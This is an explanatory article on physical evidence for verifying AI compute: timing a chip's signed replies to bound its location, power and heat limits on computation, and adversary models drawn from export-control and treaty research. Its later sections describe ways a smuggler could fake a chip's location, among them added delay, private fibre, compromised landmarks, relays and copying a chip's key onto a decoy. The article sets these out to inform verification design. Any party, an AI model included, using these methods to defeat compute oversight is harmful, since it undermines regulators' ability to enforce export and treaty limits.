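# Physical evidence in AI oversight: signal delay, electricity, heat and bandwidth

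## What a physical limit can prove, and what it leaves open

Physical evidence in AI oversight consists of measurements an outsider takes of AI computers: how quickly a chip answers a signal, how much electricity a building draws, how much heat it gives off, and how much data passes through its cables. A regulator, an inspectorate or a rival state could use these measurements to check the owner's reports about the computers. Most of the research dates from 2023 or later, and engineers have yet to build much of the equipment it describes.

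These computers contain AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). A server is a machine with several such chips, and a data centre is the building that houses the servers with their power supply, cooling and network cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, defines large-scale computing as work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. It estimates that frontier development used close to hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

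Chips do two main kinds of AI work. In training, they process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and determine its output. In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. A common unit for both kinds is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days make 21.6 million chip-hours.

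Rules on AI can apply to these things directly. An export rule may confine a chip to certain countries. A treaty may set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, defines this as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators could express the threshold as a total number of operations or as operations per second. The literature borrows terms from computer security for the two sides in checking compliance. The Prover is the party whose compliance is in question, such as a data centre operator or a state, and the Verifier is the party that checks it.

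The simplest check is to ask the Prover which chips it owns and what they ran. Most schemes start with such a declaration, but it can be false, or it can leave out some chips or some of their uses (undeclared compute). The Prover may have good reason to do either, because a company that holds back for safety loses ground to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps a treaty while its rival breaks it may end up weaker. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that some governments will see a strategic benefit in cheating, and conclude that the others can't rely on goodwill alone. Even ordinary cloud customers have a version of this problem. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that someone who rents a GPU in the cloud gets a model name, a region and a price, but cannot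 inspect the machine. The operator's logs are weak evidence because the operator's own software writes them. Measuring from outside at least partly avoids relying on that software, and a delay or power reading exposes far less of the Prover's secrets than inspecting its weights or code would.

### Four physical facts

- Nothing outruns light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply comes back after time *t*, the device that sent it is at most (speed of light × *t*) ÷ 2 away.
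- Computing consumes electrical energy. The number of operations a site performed is therefore at most the energy it used times the most operations per joule that its chips can achieve.
- That energy leaves as heat. Someone who can measure the heat can estimate the electricity without access to the meter.
- A link carries a limited number of bits per second. The data that left through it is at most its capacity times the time.

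Each physical limit gives an inequality, and some of these inequalities are firmer than others. No Prover can send a signal faster than light travels in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre travels about a third slower, so a Verifier who assumes fibre can narrow a chip's location to a smaller area, but a Prover with a radio or satellite link might send signals faster than the Verifier assumed. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses this choice. Based on some experiments with real network timings, IAPS expects that if the Verifier assumes the vacuum speed, chips close to the timing server would often answer too slowly to pass, perhaps in more than half of cases.

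The gap between physics and practice is much wider for energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, but real chips use so much more that the minimum is useless for inspection. In practice, inspectors can use a power meter reading to estimate the most computation that the best available hardware could have done with the electricity used. This is an engineering estimate that changes with every generation of chips.

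### From an inequality to a conclusion

Suppose a caller claims to be on Earth and the listener suspects she is on the Moon. The listener picks a word at random, asks her to repeat it and times her reply, which arrives after one second. Light travels 300,000 kilometres in a second, and the signal had to go out and back, so the voice came from at most 150,000 kilometres away. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so the voice did not come from there.

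Physics supplies only the figure of 150,000 kilometres. To conclude anything about the caller, the listener also needs a stopwatch that runs correctly, and needs to know that the voice was hers and not that of a friend on Earth answering for her. The timing is also useful only if the listener wants to know how far away she is, rather than what she is doing. A conclusion about AI depends on the same three conditions: the sensor reports correctly, the measured object is the right one, and the measured quantity is relevant to the rule.

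A sensor can give a wrong result without anyone meaning to cheat. Alpay and Alpay located a rented chip by timing signals from 169 internet measurement points with published positions. One point reported a delay of under a millisecond, too short for light to have made the trip from its registered position. They attribute this to an error in the registered position and discarded the reading; the other 168 placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. A sensor inside the Prover's building is harder to trust, and the Verifier would want a tamper-evident case around it. Trusting the equipment is harder still if each side fears the other's electronics. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem for network cables with passive optical splitters, so that neither party has to trust a processor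 from the other.

Failures of the right-object link are harder to notice. A fast reply shows that some device is nearby, but it could be the wrong device if someone is using a relay or a stolen key. Even a perfect meter on one power line gives no information about a second line or a building down the road.

The last link, from the quantity to the rule, is often the weakest. According to Baker and colleagues, a core problem is that nobody has a simple way to infer a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements, because the share of peak speed that a chip uses ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record cannot exclude, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the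 worst case was 1.16, so the record alone could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. When they granted the Verifier further powers, including the ability to re-run the declared work under observed conditions, the figure fell to 0.059 in the most restricted case, where most of the assurance comes from the added conditions.

Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a limit on training operations is a good rule, because a model trained with fewer operations than the limit may still be dangerous.

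### One-sided evidence

The caller in the example could have paused before she spoke, but she could not have answered before the question reached her. A measurement that the Prover can push in only one direction is one-sided evidence. A short delay gives a Verifier strong evidence that a device is near, but a long delay is evidence of very little, because the device may be far away, the network may be slow, or the Prover may have added a wait. Alpay and Alpay conclude that a quick reply to a server in an approved country places a chip near that server, while a slow reply does not show that the chip is outside a forbidden country.

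Electricity has a similar asymmetry. A Prover can waste power on pointless work but can't compute without it, so a low reading from an accurate meter that covers every supply limits how much computing the site could have done. A high reading doesn't show that AI work took place. Power readings are therefore well suited to enforcing a ceiling on computing. They are much less suited to enforcing a rule that a site must declare all its computing, because the Prover can overstate the energy the declared work needed and use the difference for undeclared computing.

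### Three ways to defeat a measurement

A Prover who wants to cheat can falsify the measurement, stay within its margin of error, or move the activity to where nothing measures it.

Some sensors can be spoofed, or fed false signals, cheaply. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Signal delay is harder to spoof because no equipment can make a signal travel faster than light. A forger has to attack another part of the measurement, such as the clock, the server's recorded position or the identity of the device that replies.

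A Prover can hide computing within the Verifier's margin of error without forging any evidence. Suppose a Verifier can account for the computing at a 100,000-chip site to within 5%. The unexplained 5% could be the work of 5,000 chips, which counts as large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition. They also point out that a Prover could hide a little work in a declared data centre and a little more in an undeclared one, so that only the total breaks the rule. To prevent this, they propose a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. A Verifier can also tighten the margin, but honest operators will then fail more often.

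A cheat can avoid a sensor entirely by moving the activity elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be hard to find, and they worry about distributed training, in which many sites work on one model. Sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. They would therefore rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for buildings. A Verifier also gains only so much by perfecting any one instrument, because a rational cheat goes wherever discovery is least likely. Baker and colleagues argue that the chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly that of the weakest check in the system.

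### How hard the Prover will try

How much of this a Verifier needs to guard against depends on who the Prover is. The literature on chip location uses three grades of adversary, which IAPS takes from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers:

- *Minimally adversarial* parties spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid discovery. The example is a US technology company under domestic regulation, and basic security is enough.
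- *Covertly adversarial* parties will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. Examples are international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments. Here the software or hardware has to be exceptionally secure.
- *Openly adversarial* parties will spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. Rogue states and their intelligence agencies belong here, and IAPS asks for provably secure systems against them.

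Physical evidence probably helps most against a covert Prover, which has to keep every reading normal for months. An openly adversarial Prover has a much easier task because it can cut the cable to the sensor. The Verifier then learns that something is wrong but can't stop it by measuring. A state that signs a treaty and cheats in secret behaves like a covert Prover but has a government's budget, and this is the threat Scher and Thiergart consider.

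Researchers differ on how strong protection against tampering must be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that it may need to be unusually reliable, because secret evasion could bring large economic or military gains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) requires only that cheating cost most adversaries more than complying and that, for the most capable, it leave evidence inspectors can later find, as in nuclear safeguards. It argues that attacks on individual chips don't scale to thousands of them. That seems right for chips, but it applies poorly when a whole site's accounts depend on a single power meter, because one successful attack is then enough to compromise them.

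### The precedent of nuclear test detection

Arms control has relied on a physical signal of this kind for decades. An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves through the rock, and instruments in other countries can detect them without the testing state's help. The best-known evasion method, which dates from 1959, is to set off the explosion in a large, deep cavity, so that most of its energy compresses gas instead of melting and deforming rock. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reviews the few real trials. In 1966 the United States fired a 0.38-kiloton device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 72. A Soviet test of 8 to 10 kilotons in 1976 reduced it by a factor of only 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. The council concluded that countries of concern to the United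 States could not credibly hide tests of 1 to 10 kilotons this way.

Disputes over suspected nuclear tests can stay open when the events are too small for monitors to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of muffling a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China called the charge groundless (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). The international monitoring network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day. The CTBTO, which runs the network, said it can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, and the network's data alone could not establish their cause (CTBTO, 2026). The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests (The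 Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026).

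## Finding a chip's location from the delay of its reply

A single AI chip, unlike an underground nuclear test, gives off nothing that would identify it from abroad, so to locate it a Verifier has to send it a message and time the reply. Researchers first used the technique to locate computers on the internet, and later adapted it to check whether cloud providers kept their customers' data in the agreed country. For AI chips, the main proposed use is to catch smuggling. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and officials can use the delay of the answer to "rule out that the chip is further away".

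### The exchange between server and chip

Researchers call such a server a landmark. The Verifier has to trust it and know its exact location.

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. The chip can sign messages with this key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before (the challenge) and starts its clock.
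3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. This reply is an attestation, which shows which chip answered. Nobody could predict the number, so nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The landmark stops its clock, checks the signature and turns the round-trip time into a greatest possible distance. On a map this gives a circle around the landmark, with the chip somewhere inside.
5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip lies inside every circle, so it lies where they all overlap.

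The landmark has to time the exchange that contains the chip's signature. If the chip proved its identity first and the landmark then timed ordinary pings (short messages that test a connection), another device on the same network could answer them.

A later IAPS design document describes how this would work in practice. The chip opens a connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks in range of the chip's claimed location. The chip's owner has to let the landmarks' messages through the firewall, since data centres usually block pings from outside. Each landmark then measures the delay about 20 times and keeps the fastest result. Congestion can only add time, so every reply gives a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, and the fastest reply gives the tightest limit.

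Most AI chips can't run this protocol alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to carry their signed messages to the network. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an honest reply passes through the server's operating system, drivers and network card, and then through the routers of the internet. Each adds a delay that varies from one reply to the next.

This version relies only on the landmark's clock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the reverse, in which the chip times the landmark's reply. The chip could then report that it is in a permitted area without revealing even roughly where. That protects the owner's privacy better, but the Verifier has to trust the chip's clock and software as well as its key.

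### From delay to distance

Let *d* be the straight-line distance between landmark and chip, *v* the fastest speed at which a signal could travel between them, and *t* the round-trip time. The signal covers at least *d* on the way out and at least *d* on the way back, so travel alone takes at least 2*d* ÷ *v*. The chip also needs some time *p* to compute its reply. Therefore

*t* ≥ 2*d* ÷ *v* + *p*

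and, rearranged,

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2 ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2.

The last step drops *p*. Because *p* can't be negative, this can make the circle larger than necessary but never too small. The two legs can differ in route and time, because the argument depends only on their total time.

A Verifier could subtract an assumed computing time to get a smaller circle, but the Prover can exploit that assumption. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that if the computing time varies, the Prover can move the chip and hide the extra travel time in the variation. A Prover who makes the chip compute faster than expected can also hide extra travel time in the time saved.

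Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in ordinary optical fibre. Because the signal has to go out and back, each millisecond of delay corresponds to at most 150 kilometres of distance at vacuum speed and 100 at fibre speed. A chip that replies after 5 milliseconds is therefore within 750 kilometres of the sender at vacuum speed, or within 500 at fibre speed. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a delay longer than 200 milliseconds cannot rule out any location, even at fibre speed.

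A Verifier might accept replies a few milliseconds slower than the fastest honest one, so that it doesn't fail chips with a busy network. By the same conversion, each millisecond of this timing slack leaves room for about 100 kilometres of hidden cable, as Rajaraman and colleagues calculate.

### Why the fibre figure is an assumption

Only the 150-kilometre figure is a physical limit. The 100-kilometre figure holds only if no faster path exists between the chip and the landmark. Microwave links through air and hollow-core fibre, which carries light through a gas-filled channel instead of glass, both send signals at almost the vacuum speed of light. Satellites with laser links can be faster than ordinary fibre on long routes, although the signal loses time going up and coming down. If a Prover had a link at nearly vacuum speed for the whole distance, a chip 750 kilometres away could appear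 to be about 500 kilometres away.

A cautious Verifier would therefore use the vacuum figure, but many honest chips would then fail. IAPS's estimate that this could happen in more than half of cases is rough, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose the nearest forbidden territory is *B* kilometres from the landmark. If the Verifier assumes that signals travel at vacuum speed, it can clear a chip only if the reply arrives within *B* ÷ 150 milliseconds. An honest chip *h* kilometres from the landmark, connected by straight fibre, takes *h* ÷ 100 milliseconds to reply. It passes only if *h* is less than two-thirds of *B*, even if routers, software and the signature add no delay. If the cable route is twice as long as the straight line, *h* has to be less than a third of *B*.

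Real routes are often that bad or worse. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and then Stockholm again, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of about 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, a delay from which a Verifier learns nothing about location. It was slightly longer than the average round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times further away.

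In its later design, IAPS proposes a third way to convert delays into distances, by calibration. The landmarks ping one another across known distances, and the Verifier fits a curve that about 95% of the observations fall below. This gives smaller circles that reflect the local network. But the limit is statistical, so some honest pairs of machines will exceed it.

### Tokyo or Shanghai

IAPS gives an example using measured delays from WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics*, which averages 30 pings between servers in pairs of cities. In it, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka.

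In the first version, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. The one-way delay to Osaka is 4.665 milliseconds, half the 9.33-millisecond round trip. At the speed of a signal in fibre, that delay means the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it can't plausibly be in China.

The conclusion is right, but by a narrow margin. The nearest Chinese territory, a strip of land beside the borders of Russia and North Korea, is roughly 960 kilometres from Osaka. The circle misses it by a few tens of kilometres, or a few tenths of a millisecond. Using the speed of light in a vacuum increases the radius to 1,400 kilometres. The circle would then include part of north-eastern China and just reach Shanghai, so this chip would fail even though its location was reported honestly. Even the smaller circle covers part of North Korea. IAPS dismisses the possibility of the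 chip being there, because the country's internet connections are so poor that a reply within 5 milliseconds is very unlikely. That argument is reasonable, but it isn't based on the speed of light.

In the second version, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese firm, which installs it in Shanghai. The one-way delay is now 24.24 milliseconds and the fibre limit is 4,848 kilometres. Shanghai is only about 1,370 kilometres from Osaka, so the signal took about three and a half times as long as it would in a straight fibre. The circle includes Shanghai, but also all of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A compliant chip in Tokyo with a badly congested connection could produce the same reading. The Verifier can't conclude that the chip is in China, only that this measurement doesn't rule it out.

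Delay can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, so the choice of landmarks matters. To show that a chip is outside China, a Verifier needs a landmark outside China, close enough to the chip that the reply is fast and the circle doesn't reach the border. A slow reply to a landmark in Beijing doesn't help, because a chip next door could wait before answering. Adding landmarks doesn't change this, because each circle excludes only what lies outside it. A Prover who delays replies can enlarge the area where the circles overlap but can't move the chip's true position out of it.

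A Verifier still has to decide what to do about slow replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that if the measurements can't rule out a restricted location, the regulator should treat the chip as if it were there. A smuggler then gains nothing by delaying replies, but honest owners with poor connections have to prove where their chips are some other way. To limit false accusations, IAPS would compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

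### Where to put the landmarks

A landmark in Tokyo would have made the example easy. The nearest Chinese territory is about 1,100 kilometres away, so a reply within about seven milliseconds would rule it out even if signals travelled at vacuum speed, and machines in the same city often answer each other in one or two. IAPS counts a place as covered if a typical reply from it produces a circle that doesn't reach any restricted country. It estimates that North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few landmarks each, because they are far from restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, a single landmark might cover only one large city or subregion. IAPS estimates that the whole world would need several dozen landmarks at most. The worked example uses fibre speed, and if the estimate does too, a Verifier who insisted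 on vacuum speed would probably need more landmarks.

Some places are too close to a border for this method to work well. Seoul is about 40 kilometres from North Korea, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 0.4 milliseconds at fibre speed, or under 0.3 at vacuum speed, to rule out the chip being across the border. The server's own software could take up much of that time. IAPS wants landmarks to be especially dense there and between Taiwan and China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a very close landmark can locate a chip very precisely, so one inside the data centre would be better still.

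A landmark's network connection matters as much as its position. IAPS recommends data centres linked directly to the internet providers that chip owners use, because a cloud company's private network can take traffic on a long detour. In countries with less developed networks, providers may also send domestic traffic abroad and back. Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* that locating many machines this way can be very slow when the landmarks are far away. They address this by using as few landmarks as possible for each machine.

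### Why not GPS or the chip's internet address?

GPS is far more precise than timing a reply, but a GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so the Verifier has to trust both the signals and the report. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin once used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. GPS signals are also weak, and the metal and electronics of a data centre often block them.

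Other methods infer a chip's position from the surrounding network, such as the phone masts or wifi stations in range, or the chip's IP address. Routers use this number to deliver the chip's data, and it indicates a country only because databases record who registered it. An owner can use a foreign address through a VPN, a service that forwards traffic through a computer elsewhere. The detour usually slows replies, so a VPN doesn't help the owner when a landmark times them.

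IAPS gives these ranges for accuracy and for the cost of forgery:

| Method | Usual accuracy | What it costs to fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | About $200 in one demonstration |
| Phone masts, wifi, IP address | 50 to 500 metres in most cities for phone tracking | Under $120 in one demonstration |
| Delay to landmarks | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Private fibre at perhaps $100 to $1,500 per mile per month |

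The two cheap demonstrations let an attacker claim to be almost anywhere. Private fibre doesn't, because it only removes detours and congestion and can't carry a signal faster than light travels in glass. A Verifier who relies on delay therefore gets a less precise location, but one that is harder to forge. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart similarly rate tracking by ping as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

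Newer signals from Europe's Galileo satellites can carry a digital signature, which prevents a forger from inventing them. An attacker could still record genuine signals and replay them later, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says a secure clock may be needed near the chip. Owners would also have to install antennas. Both that paper and IAPS consider satellites useful mainly at sites near a restricted border, where delay is least able to show which side a chip is on.

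### Measured accuracy

Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented cloud GPUs, using the speed of signals in fibre as their limit. They began with a machine in Sofia, which timed its own connections to 30 widely scattered landmarks. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. It excluded nine distant cities, including Tokyo and New York, but not Reykjavik.

They then reversed the direction and had landmarks, measuring points around the world, time their connections to the GPU's server. For an NVIDIA B200, the nearest landmark got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 79 kilometres. An older V100 had no honest landmark so close, and its smallest circle had a radius of 298 kilometres. If the signals were assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the radii would be about 119 and 447 kilometres. The results differ because of the density of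 landmarks around each chip, not the hardware. Combining all the readings narrowed the estimates to 44 kilometres for the B200 and 270 for the V100, but for a Verifier who suspects cheating, the circle around a trustworthy landmark matters more.

Another approach is to estimate where a machine most probably is, rather than set a limit on where it could be. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) takes this approach because delay is only loosely related to distance. For one landmark, other machines that answered in about 20 milliseconds were between 250 and 1,100 kilometres away. The program runs on the rented machine itself and pings about 15 landmarks spread around the machine's declared location. It then looks for other landmarks at known places whose delays to those 15 are similar to the machine's. It takes a weighted average of their positions as its estimate, moves the search there and repeats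 until the estimate settles.

In the test, one computer on a campus about 25 kilometres south of Paris stood in for the cloud machine. Ider and Laurent gave the program 24 declared locations in turn, one true and the rest cities as far away as Melbourne. The estimates were on average about 22 kilometres from the campus, and with good settings each took under two minutes. The program therefore recovered well from false declarations. The 22-kilometre average is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the true location was the same every time and a program that always answered "Paris" would have done about as well.

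They then repeated the test without the landmarks in the Paris area, so the nearest were in Reims and Tours, 135 and 185 kilometres from the computer. The average error rose to 164 kilometres with false declarations and was 304 kilometres with the true one. The program's tolerance was 100 kilometres, so an honest operator would have failed the check. Only 4 of the 24 estimates came within 50 kilometres. Ider and Laurent assume a dishonest cloud provider with fast private fibre, but they left testing that kind of fraud to later work.

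IAPS cites other research with errors below 100 kilometres, which used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. These numbers are much higher than IAPS's several dozen for the whole world because a Verifier needs landmarks across a continent to find a machine anywhere on it, but only one good landmark nearby to confirm that a chip in Tokyo is not in China. The evidence supports confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country much better than it supports finding a machine anywhere on a continent, at least for chips far from a restricted border.

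### Chips that never answer

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate locating chips by reply delay as highly effective and note that engineers have built a rudimentary version for NVIDIA's H100 chips. They also stress that the method starts to work only once an owner has installed a chip and connected it to a network. A chip in a shipping container or a warehouse can't answer a challenge, so the measurements can't detect a smuggler diverting it in transit.

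After that, the owner can switch the chip off or keep it offline, and a smuggled chip that doesn't reply looks the same as a broken one. Some data centres isolate their machines from the internet for good security reasons, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists how the protocol could work there as an open question.

The Verifier can learn more from a chip's silence if it has a register of which chips exist, who owns them and where they should be. Owners would then have to report chips that they sell or retire, and the Verifier could ask about any others that stop replying. Breakdowns can explain only a limited number of these. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. Rates will differ elsewhere, but if a tenth of an exporter's chips stopped replying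 within a year, breakdowns would be an unlikely explanation.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a slower test on the same principle for chips that don't reply. The regulator picks serial numbers at random and orders the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner probably couldn't retrieve a chip in time if it had been secretly moved to another country. Inspectors would have to check that each chip is genuine, because an owner could put the right serial number on a replica.

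Landmarks cannot locate chips that nobody enrolled, including chips without the necessary key or software and chips that a restricted country makes for itself. NVIDIA's delay-measuring software is optional, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, so it covers only chips whose owners install it. A restricted company can also get around location checks by renting chips over the internet in a country where they are legal, because the landmarks would correctly place the chips in that country.

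## How a chip's location can be faked, and two proposed defences

Someone who rents chips abroad doesn't need to fake their location, but a smuggler who wants a chip in a forbidden country to appear elsewhere has to interfere with the location check. The smuggler can target the measured delay, its conversion into a distance, or the assumption that the enrolled chip sent the reply.

### Adding delay

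The easiest attack is to delay each reply. As long as the Verifier relies only on the circles, this doesn't help an owner who has to prove that a chip is outside a restricted country. It can help if the Verifier instead estimates a single most likely position, which the circles alone can't establish.

In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues measured how far an attacker could shift such an estimate. They attacked a standard method that places the target at the centre of the region where the landmarks' circles overlap. Fifty computers on a research network took turns as the target while the other 49 served as landmarks. The researchers picked 50 false positions for each target, 40 at US universities and 10 outside North America, for a total of 2,500 attacks. The attacker knew where every landmark was and delayed the replies to each by a different amount.

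The attack gave only rough control over the reported location. Within North America, the reported centre missed the attacker's chosen position by a median of 1,143 kilometres, or 671 kilometres if the attacker also knew how the Verifier converted delay into distance. When the false position was outside North America, the smallest miss was 4,947 kilometres. But the reported location usually moved in about the right direction, which can be enough to evade a rule that depends on a border. The less informed attacker made the test's three Canadian computers appear to be in the United States 65% of the time.

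Added delay can reveal an attack because it enlarges the region of overlap. Gill and colleagues tested a rule that discards any result with a region larger than a million square kilometres. Only 36% of the less informed attacker's attempts got past it, but the figure rose to 74% when the attacker tried to move the target less than 1,000 kilometres. The better-informed attacker was more accurate but added more delay, and the rule discarded 83% of those results. IAPS describes the 74% result as an attack that can move a chip's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres. This somewhat overstates the result, because 1,000 kilometres refers to how far the attackers tried to move the target, and they typically missed by about 70% of the distance they attempted.

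Anyone can add delay, including a minimally adversarial company. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to add a different delay for each landmark. Gill and colleagues envisaged a home user doing this with a program, whereas IAPS considers it much harder and expects it mainly from a dedicated state. They probably disagree because Gill and colleagues assumed that the attacker can find out where the landmarks are.

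A uniform delay is enough to fool a Verifier with a careless rule for accepting results. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, that should be in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 kilometres away. A little added delay enlarges the region where the chip could be, so that it covers both cities. The chip will pass if the Verifier accepts any region that includes the declared site, but not if the Verifier requires the whole region to lie outside Russia.

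*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests checking the delays against the path messages take through the internet's routers. This may not help against a large company. Gill and colleagues found that location methods using router paths did worse under attack than methods using delay alone, because an attacker with a large network can fake routers as well as delays. In theory, an attacker with three or more widely separated connections to the internet could make the machine being located appear anywhere.

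### Cutting delay with private fibre

To make a distant chip seem close, an attacker needs its replies to arrive sooner than the Verifier thinks possible over that distance. Private fibre can achieve this only if the Verifier has assumed that signals travel more slowly than light does in glass.

Suppose the network around a landmark is slow, and the Verifier has calibrated its conversion to 50 kilometres for each millisecond of round-trip time. It would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 500 kilometres, but on a straight private cable the same reply could have come from 1,000 kilometres away. The conversion from delay to distance would be wrong, even though the timing was accurate and the right chip answered. The Verifier can prevent this by using a physical limit on signal speed instead, but more honest chips would then fail the check.

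IAPS notes that most research on locating computers assumes nobody will use private fibre, so no one has calculated how much delay an attacker could save. It expects faster replies to pull the estimate towards the area with the most landmarks. The estimated region would also shrink, making the false location look more certain than the true one. IAPS roughly estimates that a private fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a covertly adversarial company could afford. It thinks many potential attackers already have some of their own fibre. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends taking many measurements from many landmarks, because an attacker would find it hard to keep them all consistent with one false location. It warns that help from an internet provider would make the attack easier.

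### Taking over landmarks

A landmark is an ordinary server, and whoever controls it can report any delay they like. If the delay is false, the speed of light gives no protection, because the Verifier uses that delay to calculate the distance. IAPS cites 2021 work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who falsified a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres.

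A check that relies on one nearby landmark is even easier to fool. One false report of a fast reply would be enough for the chip to pass, and the honest landmarks further away might not contradict it, since their larger circles could include both the true and the false position. The Verifier could require two or three independent landmarks to agree, but would then need more landmarks in each city.

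Landmarks inside a restricted country would give more detailed locations, but that country's agents could access their servers physically as well as over the network. IAPS gives the example of the Chinese military accessing landmarks in China. This attack suits an openly adversarial state, or a covertly adversarial company with a state's help.

### Relaying the challenge to the real chip

An owner could also move the chip abroad and leave forwarding equipment at the approved site. In this setup, called a relay, the equipment passes each challenge to the distant chip and sends back the chip's answer. The signature is genuine and the landmark's clock is right, but the reply arrives late because of the extra trip.

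The relay therefore works only if the extra trip fits within the Verifier's timing slack. With 5 milliseconds of slack, up to 500 kilometres of fibre can go undetected. A covertly adversarial company could set up a relay with leased fibre and ordinary network equipment. The Verifier's best response is to reduce the slack.

### Copying the key

In all of these attacks, the right chip still answers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a worse attack, which is possible if the owner can read the chip's secret key. The owner copies the key to a decoy device, leaves the decoy at the approved address and ships the chip abroad. When the landmark sends a challenge, the decoy signs it and replies immediately.

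When a decoy replies using a smuggled chip's stolen key, the timing measurement is accurate, but it locates the decoy instead of the chip. Better clocks and more landmarks would only locate the decoy more precisely. Key theft is therefore the most serious of the attacks, because it gives the Verifier strong evidence for a false conclusion, whereas a chip that delays its replies only leaves the Verifier uncertain. The smuggled chip never has to go online, so no second device appears with the same key. Signing a message takes very little computing, so one cheap computer could probably answer for many smuggled chips.

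According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each NVIDIA GPU has an identity key built permanently into its hardware. The chip uses this key and measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestations. Tee and Happel note that NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, the security system that uses these keys, is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which a smuggler would have. They cite laboratory techniques that might extract the keys, but they did not extract one themselves.

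Researchers have extracted such secrets from other chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that recovered the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors. It also cites earlier work that obtained an Intel attestation key by physical means.

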